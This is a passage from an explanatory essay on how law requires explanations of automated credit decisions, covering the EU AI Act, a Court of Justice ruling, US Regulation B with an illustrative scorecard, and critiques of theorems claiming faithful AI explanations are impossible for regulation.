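Article 86 is closer to what a refused applicant needs. It entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harms them, and of the decision's main elements. Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The postponement's effect on this date is less clear, because the article is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties but covers only systems that this chapter classes as high-risk.

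Data-protection law already gives people a similar right. A phone company in the EU refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be an adequate explanation. The court said it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

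In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused credit applicant to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, and its official commentary suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must concern factors the lender actually used, so the lender can't cite home ownership based on a surrogate if the original model doesn't take it as an input. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

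For scorecards, the commentary allows the lender to find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points either with the average for all applicants or with the average for those who only just passed. The choice can matter, as in this made-up case:

| | Debts | Time in job | Payment history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's points | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| Average for all applicants | 30 | 35 | 20 |
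| Average for those who only just passed | 18 | 32 | 22 |

The applicant falls furthest behind on debts (by 20 points) when compared with all applicants, but on payment history (by 17 points) when compared with those who only just passed. Both answers are acceptable, although they could lead her to fix different things. SHAP values for a forest depend on a similar choice of comparison.

These laws require a limited explanation that is true and useful to a particular reader. The explanation doesn't have to let anyone recover every output of the model, so the standard is lower than complete faithfulness, but a badly chosen surrogate can still fail it.

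### Do the impossibility theorems limit regulation?

Rao argues that some regulation asks for the impossible. His "regulatory impossibility" theorem states that no set of rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error in those explanations. The proof relies on a lower limit for the error of any explanation of a model $f$ that is sufficiently simpler than $f$:

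$$\text{worst-case error} \ \ge\ \min_{x,\; y \ne f(x)} d\big(f(x), y\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. Complexity doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the lower limit on the error doesn't grow with it. The inequality therefore doesn't support the proof's claim that the error becomes non-negligible as the model grows more complex than people can follow. For yes-or-no outputs, the limit adds nothing to the complexity gap theorem, which guarantees only a single disagreement. For probabilities, the limit is zero, because $y$ can be arbitrarily close to $f(x)$. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't rule out a two-page explanation that matches a credit model for 99.9% of applicants.

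Rao also suggests that Article 13's requirements for interpretable output and accuracy may contradict each other. However, the Act requires the system itself to be accurate, and Article 13 doesn't require a simple replica of the model. A lender could meet both requirements with an accurate model and a good guide to interpreting its scores.

Rao's advice to regulators is better than the theorem behind it. A rule that requires "full explainability" without stating a permitted error requires a perfect explanation, and no readable explanation of a complex enough model can be perfect. He recommends stating both a maximum length and a maximum error, with stricter limits on error where the risks are higher. A company can show that such a rule is feasible by producing one explanation that meets it, but its failure to find one proves little. Regulators should be wary of companies that cite the theorem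 as an excuse.

Suzuki and Wang conclude more broadly that AI governance should assume explanations are never completely faithful. That is too strong for lending, since their inequality does not constrain a model that only approves or refuses. They acknowledge that complete faithfulness may be achievable where people accept a simpler model in place of the AI system, with some loss of performance.

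The assumption is prudent for large language models, but mostly because of what researchers have found when they tried to explain them. A regulator can't use the inequality to work out how long an explanation of a given system must be, because nobody can calculate the complexity of real tasks. Since the inequality covers only complete faithfulness, it also doesn't justify accepting an explanation with 80% fidelity when one with 95% is available.

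A regulator can avoid asking whether an explanation is faithful to the model when a transparent model would be adequate. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. A lender could comply by training an additive model on the same records and publishing the accuracy of both models.
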